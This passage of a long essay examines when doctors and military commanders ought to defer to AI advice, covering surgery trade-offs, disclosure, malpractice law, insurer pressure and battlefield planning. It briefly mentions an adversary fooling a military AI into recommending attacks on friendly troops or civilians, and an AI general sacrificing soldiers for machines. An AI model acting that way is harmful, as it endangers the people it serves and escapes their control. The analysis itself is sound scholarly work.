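The AI recommends surgery because its designers built it to maximise survival. The patient says he would rather have a shorter life at home than a longer one in care.

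To keep the sums simple, suppose that he would lose his independence at the start, if at all, and that losing it would not affect how long he lives. Let *w* be the value he puts on a month of dependence, as a fraction of the value of an independent month. Measured in independent months, the options are worth:

- surgery: 30 × (0.6 + 0.4*w*) = 18 + 12*w*
- no surgery: 24 × (0.9 + 0.1*w*) = 21.6 + 2.4*w*

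Surgery is better for him only if *w*, the value he places on a dependent month relative to an independent one, is above 0.375. If *w* is 0.5, he should have the operation, because it gives him the equivalent of 24 independent months and the alternative gives him 22.8. If *w* is 0.2, he should not, because the operation gives him 20.4 and the alternative gives him 22.1.

The AI counted only months of life, which in effect set *w* at 1. Its forecasts don't support that figure, however accurate they are, and a doctor who defers to the whole recommendation also adopts that figure. She can defer to the four numbers in the table if the system has proved better than she is at predicting them, but she has to ask the patient for *w*.

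The doctor should be just as careful about changing the forecasts. Suppose she tells the patient that his risk of dependence after surgery is 25 per cent, because he seems fit for his age. Surgery then comes out ahead, by 22.5 to 21.6, even if a dependent month is worth nothing to him. If she has no good evidence for the lower figure, she will have made the choice for him out of optimism.

Real systems have contained similar preferences. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked treatments likely to maximise a patient's lifespan above those most likely to preserve quality of life. He thinks this poses little threat as long as the doctor knows which values a system contains and discusses the options with the patient. He points out that textbooks and doctors have built-in preferences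 too. But a doctor will often learn about a system's values only if the supplier discloses them.

Durán and Jongsma would have the AI rank the suitable treatments and add their risks and side effects. But a ranking needs a standard, and ranking by survival would put surgery first again. Separate forecasts for each outcome the patient cares about would serve him better. "Losing independence" could mean needing help with washing or with shopping, and he may fear only the first. He may also care less about average survival than about his chance of being alive for a wedding next spring. If some patients die in the operation, surgery could lower that chance even while it raises average survival.

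### If the AI asks about his values itself

Now suppose the AI interviews the patient, estimates *w* at 0.2 and recommends against surgery. Its advice then reflects his priorities instead of its designers'. It might learn his priorities better than a busy doctor would, because it can spend an hour asking about them and phrase the same question in several ways.

However, the patient's answers may depend on how the AI asks. A man who has just heard about nursing homes may place less value on a month of life dependent on others than one who has just heard about people living well with help. Researchers could test whether patients give similar answers a week later or when the wording changes, and whether they later regret their decisions. But no medical test can reveal what someone values, so it would be hard to show that the AI is more accurate about this than the patient himself.

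This step can be explained to the patient. The AI can tell him that, on its forecasts, surgery is the better choice if he values eight months of dependence at least as much as three months of independence. If he does not, he can reject the advice. He and his doctor would still be deferring to the forecasts, but he would decide for himself how much each outcome is worth to him.

The case is harder if the AI has evidence that his values will change. Suppose most people who lost their independence after this operation had valued a dependent month at a fifth of an independent one beforehand, but later valued it at half. The patient should hear this, because it is a fact about people like him, but it doesn't settle whether he should go by what he thinks now or by what he would probably think later. If the system used the later figure without telling him, it would recommend surgery to a man who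 had clearly said he didn't want to take the risk.

### Does a doctor have to own the risk?

In an October 2026 commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine, which UVA Research News quotes at length, the doctors Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that managing a patient's care can't be reduced to a correct answer. Trials and guidelines lean towards the populations that researchers studied, and real patients often have several illnesses or different goals. They write that departing from the "technically correct answer" is often good medicine, and they think a human must answer for that choice, however accurate AI becomes.

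They therefore see accountability as the doctor's lasting role. In their view, she really owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. They expect a doctor who must answer for the result to weigh the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and to consider which choices would preserve her relationship with the patient if things go badly. The American Medical Association likewise makes doctors responsible for balancing competing risks and reflecting each patient's preferences.

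Suppose a large trial found that 20 in 1,000 patients suffered serious avoidable harm when an AI alone managed their care, and 30 in 1,000 when doctors had the final say. If the doctor's stake is supposed to matter because it leads to better decisions, this result would be strong evidence against the argument.

A personal stake in the decision can also push a doctor away from what is best for the patient. A BMJ article (2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a cyst on a thyroid scan and judges it harmless, while an AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision and may be liable if the AI was right. She therefore has a personal interest in ordering a biopsy, whether or not the patient would want one.

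The trial would not refute the claim that somebody must answer for the result, but a hospital or a supplier could do this by investigating mistakes, compensating patients and correcting the system. A doctor who signs off on advice she cannot assess doesn't own the decision by Parsons and Rodman's test, because she isn't reasoning about it. Accountability alone is a weak reason to give her the final say if ten more patients in every 1,000 would be seriously harmed as a result.

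Their strongest point is that care has no single correct answer, because this affects what the trial should measure. An AI that sent everyone like the 79-year-old for surgery would do well on average survival but treat him badly. If AI-only care also did better on independence, regret and patients' own goals, the remaining question would be whether patients want a person to share the responsibility with them. Many may, which is a good reason to offer a doctor to those who want one, but does little to justify requiring one for everyone else.

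### Telling patients about the AI

Patients give informed consent when they agree to a treatment after learning what it involves, what the risks are and what else they could do. Writers disagree about whether informed consent also requires patients to know that an AI was involved. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. Hatherley denies that doctors have a general moral duty to tell patients about AI that only supports the doctor's decisions, and he rejects four arguments for such a duty.

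The first argument for disclosure is that AI brings risks, such as bias or poor performance in a new hospital. Hatherley replies that hospitals should fix an unsafe system or stop using it, rather than ask patients to accept the danger. The second is that patients can't exercise a right to refuse AI unless they know it is being used, but he thinks this right is too broad. The third is that many patients would decide differently if they knew. He answers that patients' reactions can't determine what doctors must reveal, since in a homophobic society this rule would oblige gay doctors to disclose their sexuality. The fourth is that opaque advice undermines shared decisions. He replies that mentioning the AI would not make its advice easier to explain. He also fears that hospitals would use disclosure to avoid blame when a system harms someone.

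Hatherley also compares the AI with other influences on a doctor, such as a half-remembered lecture or her last 30 patients, which nobody expects her to list. The comparison is fair when the doctor weighs the AI's output with everything else, but when she defers to it, the AI is more like a consultant who made the diagnosis. Hatherley might object that the AI then plays too large a part, but that may be justified if it is better than the doctor at the task. A doctor who defers should therefore tell the patient, though she needn't mention every program that sharpened the image. She could say that she can't see the bleed herself and is relying on software with a better record than hers.

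Surveys suggest that many patients would care whether their doctor relies on AI. In December 2022, 60 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Attitudes may have changed since, because far more people now use AI themselves. A 2025 experiment by Moritz Reis and colleagues in JAMA Network Open provided some evidence that people are averse to doctors who use AI, as opposed to the AI itself. Hatherley had written in 2024 that there was none. In the experiment, American adults rated fictitious doctors as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the doctors' advertisements mentioned AI. Doctors therefore have a motive to keep quiet about using it, which is a reason not to leave disclosure entirely to them.

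### Refusing the AI, or insisting on it

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, whom Hatherley discusses, defend a patient's right to refuse AI. The weak form of this right covers diagnosis and treatment planning done entirely by AI, while the strong form covers any involvement of AI. They base the strong form on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the fear that AI will take control of key institutions. Hatherley objects that this reasoning would let patients refuse any medical practice with worrying effects on society. The strong form could also force hospitals to keep a second set of scanners that work without machine learning.

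These are good objections to the strong form, but a hospital could grant a more modest request. A patient who distrusts the software could ask for a human to read his scan, and the doctor should tell him how much accuracy he is likely to lose. He may still refuse the treatment, whatever the hospital can offer.

A right to insist on the treatment an AI recommends would go further than the right to refuse treatment, because it could oblige a doctor to do something she believes is harmful. Suppose the 79-year-old wanted the operation because the AI had recommended it, and his surgeon disagreed. If she accepts the forecasts and objects only because she thinks a 40 per cent risk of dependence is too high, she is replacing his values with her own, and she should operate or refer him to a surgeon who will.

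If the doctor thinks the forecast is wrong because the AI lacked information, such as the results of the patient's heart scan, she should enter it and run the forecast again. She may still decline to operate if she has good reason to believe surgery would harm him, but she should tell him what the AI advised and help him get a second opinion.

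## Do courts, insurers and employers push doctors to follow AI?

A surgeon who declines to follow an AI's advice may have to justify herself to a court, an insurer or her own hospital. Berz (2026) concludes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors currently have no general legal duty to follow AI. But in experiments, mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI, and a large American insurer reportedly gave its staff targets for following an algorithm's predictions.

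### How a duty could arise without a new law

A patient who sues for negligence must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. English courts still use the test from Bolam, a 1957 case. A doctor is not negligent under this test if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The patient, Bolam, was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy after his doctors gave him no relaxant drug and did not hold him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about these precautions. In 1997, the House of Lords made clear in Bolitho that the medical opinion must also have a logical basis.

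With no change in the wording, this test could come to require doctors to follow an AI:

1. While few doctors use a program, ignoring it is accepted practice.
2. When some doctors rely on it and others don't, both groups can point to responsible colleagues who do the same.
3. Once nearly all competent doctors rely on it, a doctor who ignores it has few colleagues to point to, and they may have no logical defence of their practice.

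A court could intervene before the third stage. Berz notes that English judges have already used the Bolitho test to question doctors who failed to use available diagnostic technology, in a case where harm was unlikely but would have been grave.

An AI's accuracy affects this process only indirectly, by changing what doctors do or by making the old practice hard to defend. Doctors might also follow an AI mainly because they fear lawsuits, which is a worse reason than its accuracy. Their caution would then become the common practice against which a court judges the next doctor.

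Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that once machine-learning systems prove better at diagnosis, existing malpractice law will make their use the standard of care. Doctors and machines may do best together at first, because they make different kinds of mistakes. As the machines improve, the legal and ethical pressure to leave diagnosis to them could become overwhelming, and the same might later happen with treatment.

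Froomkin and colleagues fear that malpractice law would then undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Medical databases would fill with machine diagnoses, and doctors might struggle to audit or understand later decisions based on them. Methods that do well in early tests often do worse in practice, and opaque systems would make such a decline harder to notice. Froomkin and colleagues therefore want to change the standard of care so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

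Their worry about losing an independent check is well founded, since doctors in the experiments with the invented drug rarely noticed that the AI's labels were useless. The remedy is less convincing, because if doctors' overrides do more harm than good, keeping the check would lead to more wrong diagnoses. A doctor who agrees with the AI nearly every time because she is afraid of a lawsuit also provides little independent check.

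### When should a court expect a doctor to follow the AI?

Berz denies that accuracy alone could create a duty. She is writing about systems that find patterns in medical data, such as programs that read scans, and she leaves out generative AI. On her account, a duty to follow such a system's advice can arise only under four conditions:

- Regulators have approved the system.
- A body such as NICE, which issues guidance for Britain's National Health Service, has endorsed it.
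- The patient is within the range of cases for which it was designed.
- The doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it made this recommendation.

If all four hold, a doctor who departs from the advice should be ready to explain why. Berz takes a similar approach to doctors who don't use an endorsed tool at all. Good explanations would be that the tool was unavailable, that the patient had refused it or that the case was unlike those the tool was built for, but general unease about AI would not be enough.

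One of her reasons is that an AI can do better than doctors on average and still harm a minority of patients. Suppose an AI misdiagnoses 4 per cent of 900 patients in one group and 20 per cent of 100 patients in another, while doctors misdiagnose 10 per cent of both. The AI makes 56 mistakes in total and the doctors make 100. But if doctors always had to follow the AI, mistakes in the smaller group would double, from 10 to 20. This is a good argument against a blanket duty, though not against a narrower one. If doctors followed the AI only for the larger group, the total would fall to 46.

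Berz also thinks a patient would have to show that the AI was better than the doctor they are suing, since an AI that beats the average doctor may not beat that doctor. This fits poorly with Berz's own explanation that negligence law holds all doctors to a common standard and makes no allowance for the less skilled. The argument works better for an outstanding specialist who can show that her record is better than the software's.

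A hospital could satisfy a court that it has met the fourth condition without helping its doctors much. Berz suggests meeting it with tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the system. In Sarah Jabbour's study, similar highlighting did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

Berz and Froomkin's team disagree less than they seem to. Berz accepts that if doctors come to regard a system as reliable for certain tasks, professional custom may replace formal endorsement, and a doctor who departs from the system's advice will have to justify doing so. Her conditions would slow the process that Froomkin and colleagues predict and give public bodies some control over it. But once a system had met those conditions, a busy doctor would have much the same reason to stop questioning its advice.

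### What mock jurors decide

Most malpractice claims settle out of court, and the rest can take years, so researchers have tested people's reactions with invented cases. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to judge radiologists who had missed something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the two cases, one in which the radiologist missed a brain bleed and one in which the radiologist missed a cancer in the chest and the patient died after treatment was delayed.

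The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9 per cent of the mock jurors sided with the patient, compared with 50.0 per cent when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent. Among jurors who read about the bleed with no mention of AI, the share siding with the patient was just over 56 per cent. Rejecting a correct flag therefore raised that share by about 17 percentage points, while having an AI make the same mistake lowered it by only about six.

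Jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist when they were told about the AI's errors. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI is wrong when it clears a scan cut the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right. A radiologist who had overruled a flag would want jurors to know how often the software's flags are right when a radiologist sees nothing.

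Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the team's next experiment, in which 282 participants read about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75 per cent found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan once, and 53 per cent when the radiologist read it twice, although the radiologist's conclusion and the patient's brain damage were the same.

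The second reading apparently convinced some jurors that the radiologist had taken care. It would help patients only if it led to fewer missed bleeds, which the experiment could not test. It also takes some of the time that a hospital may have bought the software to save.

Real jurors hear from expert witnesses and argue with one another, so actual verdicts may differ from these. But Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the second study, points out that hospitals can still use such figures when deciding whether to settle a claim or how doctors should work with an AI.

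### Following and refusing both carry a risk

A doctor who agrees with the AI can still be held liable. Half of the mock jurors sided with the patient even when both the doctor and the AI had missed the bleed. Berz imagines a tool for the early detection of brain tumours that fails to flag one. The doctor orders no further tests, and by the time anyone finds the tumour the harm is irreversible. If NICE had endorsed the tool, a court would normally start from the view that relying on it was reasonable. The doctor could still be negligent if she had used it for cases it was not designed for, ignored a known weakness or overlooked other evidence. Berz thinks the doctor may also have a duty to investigate further when the patient's life is at risk and the system gives no discernible reason for its answer.

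The jurors' figures give a rough idea of how the two risks compare. Suppose a doctor and an AI favour different treatments, exactly one of which is right, and that a wrong choice always harms the patient equally and leads to a trial. Let *p* be the chance that the doctor is right. Using the percentages from the case of the bleed, her chance of losing in court is:

- 0.729 × (1 − *p*) if she overrides the AI
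- 0.5 × *p* if she follows it

The two are equal when *p* is about 0.59. So if she is between 50 and 59 per cent sure of her own treatment, overriding the AI is better for the patient, but following it is safer for the doctor.

On these figures, the law distorts her choice only when she is nearly undecided. If she is 70 per cent sure she is right, overriding is better for both of them. If the AI is right in 77 per cent of its disagreements with her, as in the earlier example, following it is usually better for both. If a second look lowers the first figure from 72.9 to 53 per cent, the break-even point falls to about 51 per cent and the conflict almost disappears. These numbers are only an illustration, because jurors may well react differently to a wrong treatment than to a missed bleed.

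Jurors may also care whether the AI recommends standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer found that a doctor could reduce her risk of liability by accepting an AI's advice to give standard care. When the AI recommended something unusual, she got no similar protection from rejecting its advice and giving standard care. Doctors have long relied on standard care as a defence, and it should be a strong one under the Bolam test, but an AI's contrary advice may weaken it.

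A doctor who is afraid to overrule the AI can often order another test instead. Ordering a test mainly to avoid a lawsuit is called defensive medicine. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and five of these patients are ill. If missing the illness is 50 times as bad as a needless test, testing everyone prevents harm equal to 250 needless tests but causes 995 of them, so the patients as a group would be better off without the tests. But a needless test does the radiologist little harm, while any of the five missed illnesses could put her in front of a jury that knows the AI was right.

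Grayson Baird, who worked on both mock-jury studies, says that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this exposes patients to the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests and raises health costs for everyone. But tests ordered out of fear aren't always wasteful. In Geneva, about 6 per cent of the patients whom only the software flagged had a bleed. That is well above the 2 per cent threshold in the earlier example, so a radiologist there who ordered a further scan to protect herself would probably also have been doing what was best for the patient.

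### Moving liability away from the doctor

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) that the policy would hold hospitals, insurers and technology vendors responsible for harmful errors if they had required doctors to use the product. It would also require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

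Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the association's broader liability framework, from October, also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. These clauses can require a customer to cover the vendor's losses if somebody sues.

The doctors have a reasonable complaint. An AI may recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an out-of-date diagnosis. The doctor may be unable to check what information it used, yet contracts can still leave her with the blame. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama about a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, which illustrates how blame can fall on the person using a tool. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The agreement gave doctors formal authority, but it could not ensure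 that they had enough time and information to exercise that authority.

But the policy would solve only part of the problem. As Bettelheim describes it, the shield covers a doctor who properly uses an AI that turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't obviously cover one who overrides an AI that turns out to be right. If the law protected only the first doctor, the second term in the calculation above would fall to zero, and following the AI would be legally safer however sure she was that it was wrong. The shield could therefore make doctors less willing to correct an AI's mistakes.

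The part about compulsory products could have the opposite effect, because a hospital that had to pay for an AI's errors would have a reason to let its doctors overrule it, at least where overrides prevented more harm than they caused. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how well the systems work, because a hospital may be unable to spot flaws in a black box. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants American regulators to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of how risky a product is.

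### Targets, alerts and records

One of the best-documented cases of institutional pressure comes from health insurance. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long elderly patients would need in rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. For a single 20-day stay, that would be a margin of about five hours. Former employees told STAT that staff who strayed from the predictions risked discipline or dismissal.

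UnitedHealth replied that the tool served as a guide and did not determine coverage. That may be formally accurate, but with a target that tight, staff had little real authority to depart from the tool's output. Patients' families sued, and in February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed part of the case to proceed. The pressure fell on the insurer's employees rather than on the treating doctors. Still, a doctor who thinks her patient needs another week of rehabilitation can do little for him if the insurer stops paying and he can't afford it.

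Hospitals can pressure their own staff more directly, as they did with Hart and the nurse at UC Davis. National Nurses United, an American union, surveyed about 1,000 nurses in 2023. Some 24 per cent said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in their patients' interest. Of these, only 17 per cent said they were free to override it, while 31 per cent said they were not allowed to and 34 per cent said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns against many uses of AI in hospitals, so these percentages may not be typical of nurses in general, but they suggest that Hart and the UC Davis nurse were not isolated cases.

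Recording overrides can discourage them even when the purpose is safety. Berz wants doctors to document how they came to accept, modify or reject an AI's output. She warns that if a defendant had a duty to keep such records and didn't, a court may draw conclusions in the patient's favour. Good records would also give hospitals badly needed evidence on whether their doctors' overrides help or harm patients. But a manager could use them to single out the doctors who disagree with the AI most often, and a patient's lawyer could use them to find every warning a doctor rejected. If a hospital asks for a written reason only when a doctor overrides the AI, it also makes agreeing quicker than overriding.

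### Laws that require a human decision

Some laws limit how far an institution can rely on AI. A California law that took effect in January 2025 bars insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may make that decision, and any AI the insurer uses must take account of the patient's own medical history. In early 2024, federal officials told private insurers in Medicare that they could not stop paying for care based only on a predicted length of stay.

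Requiring a human decision doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks about the case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months using a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. A law that requires only a doctor's decision is hard to enforce against reviews this short unless regulators can check how long the doctor took and what she looked at.

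The medical profession wants to keep a human role in decisions. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies under which AI should assist with clinical and coverage decisions but not make them by itself, and it has since opposed licensing AI as a physician. It has been less keen on rules that make doctors responsible for checking the software, and it opposed part of a federal anti-discrimination rule when the government proposed it. As finalised in 2024, that part requires doctors to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, which gives them a legal reason not to follow an AI blindly.

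In Europe, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that human overseers be able to override an AI system and to remain aware of automation bias. It does not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of August 2027 for these products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028.

The power to override an AI is of limited use to a doctor who fears punishment for overriding it, and clinicians in California may still fear this after the governor's veto. The European Act goes a little further, because Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give human overseers the necessary training, authority and support. If a hospital disciplined a doctor for overriding an AI too often, she might argue that it had denied her that authority, but she could not rely on Article 26 until it applied to the device.

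## Should a commander follow a plan she cannot understand?

A doctor who follows or overrules an AI is usually responsible for one patient at a time. A commander may send hundreds of people into danger, and she rarely has a record that shows how good the AI's advice is. She can still have good reason to follow a plan she cannot understand if her army has tested such plans and found them reliable. The law of war requires her to check what the plan would hit, but not to follow it. In that check, an AI's warning that a target is civilian should count for more than its advice to attack.

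### Advice that looks like a mistake

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game shocked the experts watching. Fan Hui, a European champion who was judging the match, said afterwards that humans never play such a move because it is bad. AlphaGo estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human would have chosen it. Later commentary suggested that the move won the game, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

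The philosopher Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military AI to have it too. He imagines software that recommends sending a tank into a town. Officers learn to send soldiers on foot instead, because enemy infantry can easily destroy a tank in narrow streets. The software may have calculated that the streets are almost certainly empty, and that only a tank has the speed and firepower to dislodge an enemy digging in near a vital bridge. If it doesn't show these calculations, the commander sees only advice that contradicts her training.

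In DARPA's simulated dogfights, the AI program often fired while flying straight at its opponent. Human pilots attack from behind because head-on passes are so dangerous that air forces forbid them in training. The tactic worked in the simulator, where collisions don't kill anyone.

Simpson thinks the greatest advantage of such software is the advice that a commander would be inclined to reject. Suppose a staff's own plans would win 60 of 100 battles. An AI proposes much the same plan as the staff in 80 of those battles and a plan that baffles them in the other 20. In those 20, the staff's plans would win 12 battles and the AI's would win 16. A commander who always follows the AI therefore wins 64 battles, while one who rejects every plan that baffles her wins 60, the same number as without the AI.

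But if only 8 of the 20 baffling plans succeed, she wins 56 battles by following the AI and would win more by rejecting those 20. The AI's record on the 80 ordinary plans would be the same in both cases, so her decision should depend on its record when experienced people disagree with it, as with the bleed-detection software.

She may also be able to understand a plan she would never have thought of. Once Fan Hui had seen how the game developed, he admired the way move 37 connected all the stones AlphaGo had already played. A commander who is told that the streets are empty can send a drone to look. If they are, she has her own reason to send the tank. So she may get much of the advantage without deferring, if the software shows its assumptions and she has time to check them.

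### Simpson's case for a duty to comply

A commander who follows a plan she cannot understand risks her mission and her soldiers' lives. Simpson points out that the plan also moves risk from some soldiers to others. For example, a larger reserve may be safer for the soldiers in it but more dangerous for those at the front, who won't know that a human would have deployed them differently. Training with the system would help her judge when to trust it, but an exercise doesn't involve the real enemy, who will change his tactics once he sees what the system does.

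Simpson considers an objection from medicine, where writers such as Bjerring and Busch worry that opaque advice undermines the patient's part in the decision. He accepts this for medicine, because a patient who prefers an explanation to a more accurate answer risks his own health. Soldiers agreed to face danger when they enlisted, but they can't refuse individual orders they dislike. Their commander owes it to them to impose only the risks the mission requires. She therefore can't accept extra deaths for the sake of a plan she can explain. Simpson concludes that if the AI's plan would better achieve her objective and protect her troops and civilians, "and this is known within their military", she has a duty to comply.

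This is a strong argument against a commander who prefers her own plan out of pride, but its last condition is very hard to meet. Simpson accepts that nobody can know, before or after the battle, whether a surprising plan was less risky than a human one. At most, an army could know that plans of this kind usually do better. For language models, even the basic testing is missing. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), AI companies largely set their own safety tests, which don't cover international law or military decision support.

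Simpson also treats explanation as one of the "softer" values, but it can help win a battle. Like the doctor who knows why she suspected pneumonia, a commander who knows that the tank's route depends on empty streets can change her mind if enemy infantry appear. If the tank's crew know this too, they can do the same when they lose radio contact.

If a plan fails, Simpson would mostly not blame the commander. She can judge a recommendation she doesn't understand only by the system's general reliability, and it was somebody else's job to establish that. If she used the system as her superiors had authorised, responsibility rests mainly with the people and institutions that approved and regulate it. Sometimes nobody will be to blame, because the institution took proper care and the expected benefits justified the risk. For autonomous weapons, he accepts this excuse only if they pose less risk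 to non-combatants than a force without them would, and as little as the technology allows.

Commanders would also lose their claim to praise. Simpson expects "post-heroic" war, in which soldiers still need leaders at the front but nobody admires the general who planned the campaign.

His clearest example of lost responsibility is a sailor whose ship is being attacked by a swarm of drones. She holds down a button while a defence system shoots at 1,000 of them in five seconds. She is in the loop, because the guns stop if she lets go, but she can't judge any of the shots. But a commander with a day to plan an attack can question the plan's assumptions, ask for alternatives and look for facts that the software lacks. If she does none of this, it is much less clear that the blame should pass to the people who bought the system.

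### Centaurs and minotaurs

The defence analyst Paul Scharre's model for teams of people and machines is the centaur, which has a human head and a horse's body. The human directs the team, and the machines supply speed, sensors and firepower. Scharre argues that such teams will usually beat either humans or machines fighting alone, partly because AI struggles with unexpected situations and moral judgement.

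Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect the reverse, with AI directing human soldiers, as a minotaur has a bull's head on a human body. They argue that AI has improved at mental work faster than robots have improved at handling objects or crossing rough ground, so an army can replace the officer who chooses targets more easily than the soldiers who load the gun or clear a building. Amazon's warehouses already work this way, with software deciding which goods to send and people fetching them.

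This could happen without any army formally putting an AI in command. Suppose a soldier's headset combines data from drones, satellites and other soldiers' cameras, and labels someone ahead as a threat. The soldier has far less information than the system, and hesitating could get his friends killed. Sparrow and Henschke expect such advice to acquire the force of an order. In the terms used earlier, officers would keep formal authority while the software gained real authority.

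They think there is a strong moral case for this. AI direction could prevent friendly fire, and by finding targets faster it could give the enemy less time to shoot. Commanders have a duty not to expose their troops to needless danger, and a country fighting for a just cause has good reason to field the most effective force it can. If AI-directed units lost fewer soldiers, a general who insisted on human direction would have to justify the extra deaths.

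But the idea of machines sending people to die troubles Sparrow and Henschke too. An AI general might sacrifice soldiers to clear the way for a more valuable machine. Sparrow and Henschke answer that this is partly a doubt about how well the AI works, which casualty figures could settle. A deeper worry is that the AI would treat soldiers merely as tools, which Kant held we must never do. A related worry is that soldiers would be subject to arbitrary power, because a machine can't give reasons or answer them. Sparrow and Henschke reply that human generals also use soldiers for larger purposes and can't always justify their orders to the troops.

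That reply is only partly convincing. Soldiers can't argue with a human general during a battle, but an inquiry can question the general later, and the government can dismiss or prosecute him. Soldiers under an AI would need somebody who could be held to account in the same way. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the law will assign responsibility to a human further up the chain of command. They also note that a team can be a minotaur on one level and part of a centaur on another, as when a human officer commands several AI squad leaders. This would partly answer the objection if the officer set the AIs' aims and limits and could remove them.

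Three writers from the US Army War College argue in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that minotaurs may be appropriate for tactical and operational decisions, but that humans should lead at the strategic level. They note that in the teams of humans and computers that once dominated chess, the human adds nothing when the team has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move.

That is a reason to divide decisions more by the time available than by rank. A captain planning tomorrow's attack may have longer to think than a general whose headquarters is under fire. Planning time also depends partly on how armies use AI. The US military takes 72 hours to plan a day's air missions, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) argue in *Beyond Targeting* that AI could greatly shorten this. A staff could use some of the saved time to check the AI's plan, or all of it to fly more missions.

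### How war differs from Go

AlphaGo's designers built it to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin, so it would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a large one. This makes sense in Go, where a narrow win counts as much as any other, and Simpson thinks it helps to explain why AlphaGo's moves surprised people. The choice of goal matters much more in war. Suppose one plan for taking a bridge has a 90 per cent chance of success but would leave 200 soldiers dead, while another has an 89 per cent chance and would leave 40 dead. Software that maximises the chance of success will recommend the first plan, even though 160 more soldiers would die to raise that chance by one percentage point.

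A plan can therefore look wasteful because it serves the wrong goal, even if the software has calculated well. Before she defers, a commander should find out what goal the software was set. Like the 79-year-old considering surgery, she can accept the forecasts without accepting the value the software assigns to each outcome. But she can't ask everyone at risk what they would prefer, as his doctor can ask him.

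Go players also see the whole board and can't put false stones on it, whereas an enemy in war can use decoys. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, warn that an enemy might even trick a system into recommending attacks on friendly troops or civilians. Advice from a system the enemy has fooled may look the same to a commander as a brilliant plan, since both contradict what her officers expect, so she can't infer from her surprise that the AI has seen further than she has.

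Surprise may also be less useful if both sides have good AI. The 1-in-10,000 estimate was the chance that a human player would make move 37, and a second copy of AlphaGo might well have predicted it. An enemy with similar software could use it to work out what the commander is likely to do next.

AlphaGo could also practise on a scale that no army can match. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing itself 4.9 million times under exactly the rules it would face in a match. Combat simulations are far less reliable. Sparrow and Henschke expect that AI will be able to direct whole operations if simulations improve, but a better model of the terrain would not show what a particular enemy intends to do.

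These differences weaken the comparison with Go most for battle plans and least for the routine work that supports them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose using AI to organise the supply of ammunition to artillery units. If the software suggests an odd delivery schedule, the staff can check whether the lorries have enough fuel and will arrive in time. But much of the necessary information is in slides and spreadsheets held only by individual units, so a commander may know that a battery has run out of shells when the software has no record of it. Like Hart's catheter, this is a sound reason to question the advice.

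### Must she use the more accurate system?

The law of war doesn't require commanders to choose the best plan. A general who loses a battle because she ignored good advice has not broken its rules on protecting civilians, which govern her choice of targets and how she attacks them.

The main rule on checking targets is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Some countries, including Israel, have not ratified the treaty, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the rule probably binds every country as customary law.

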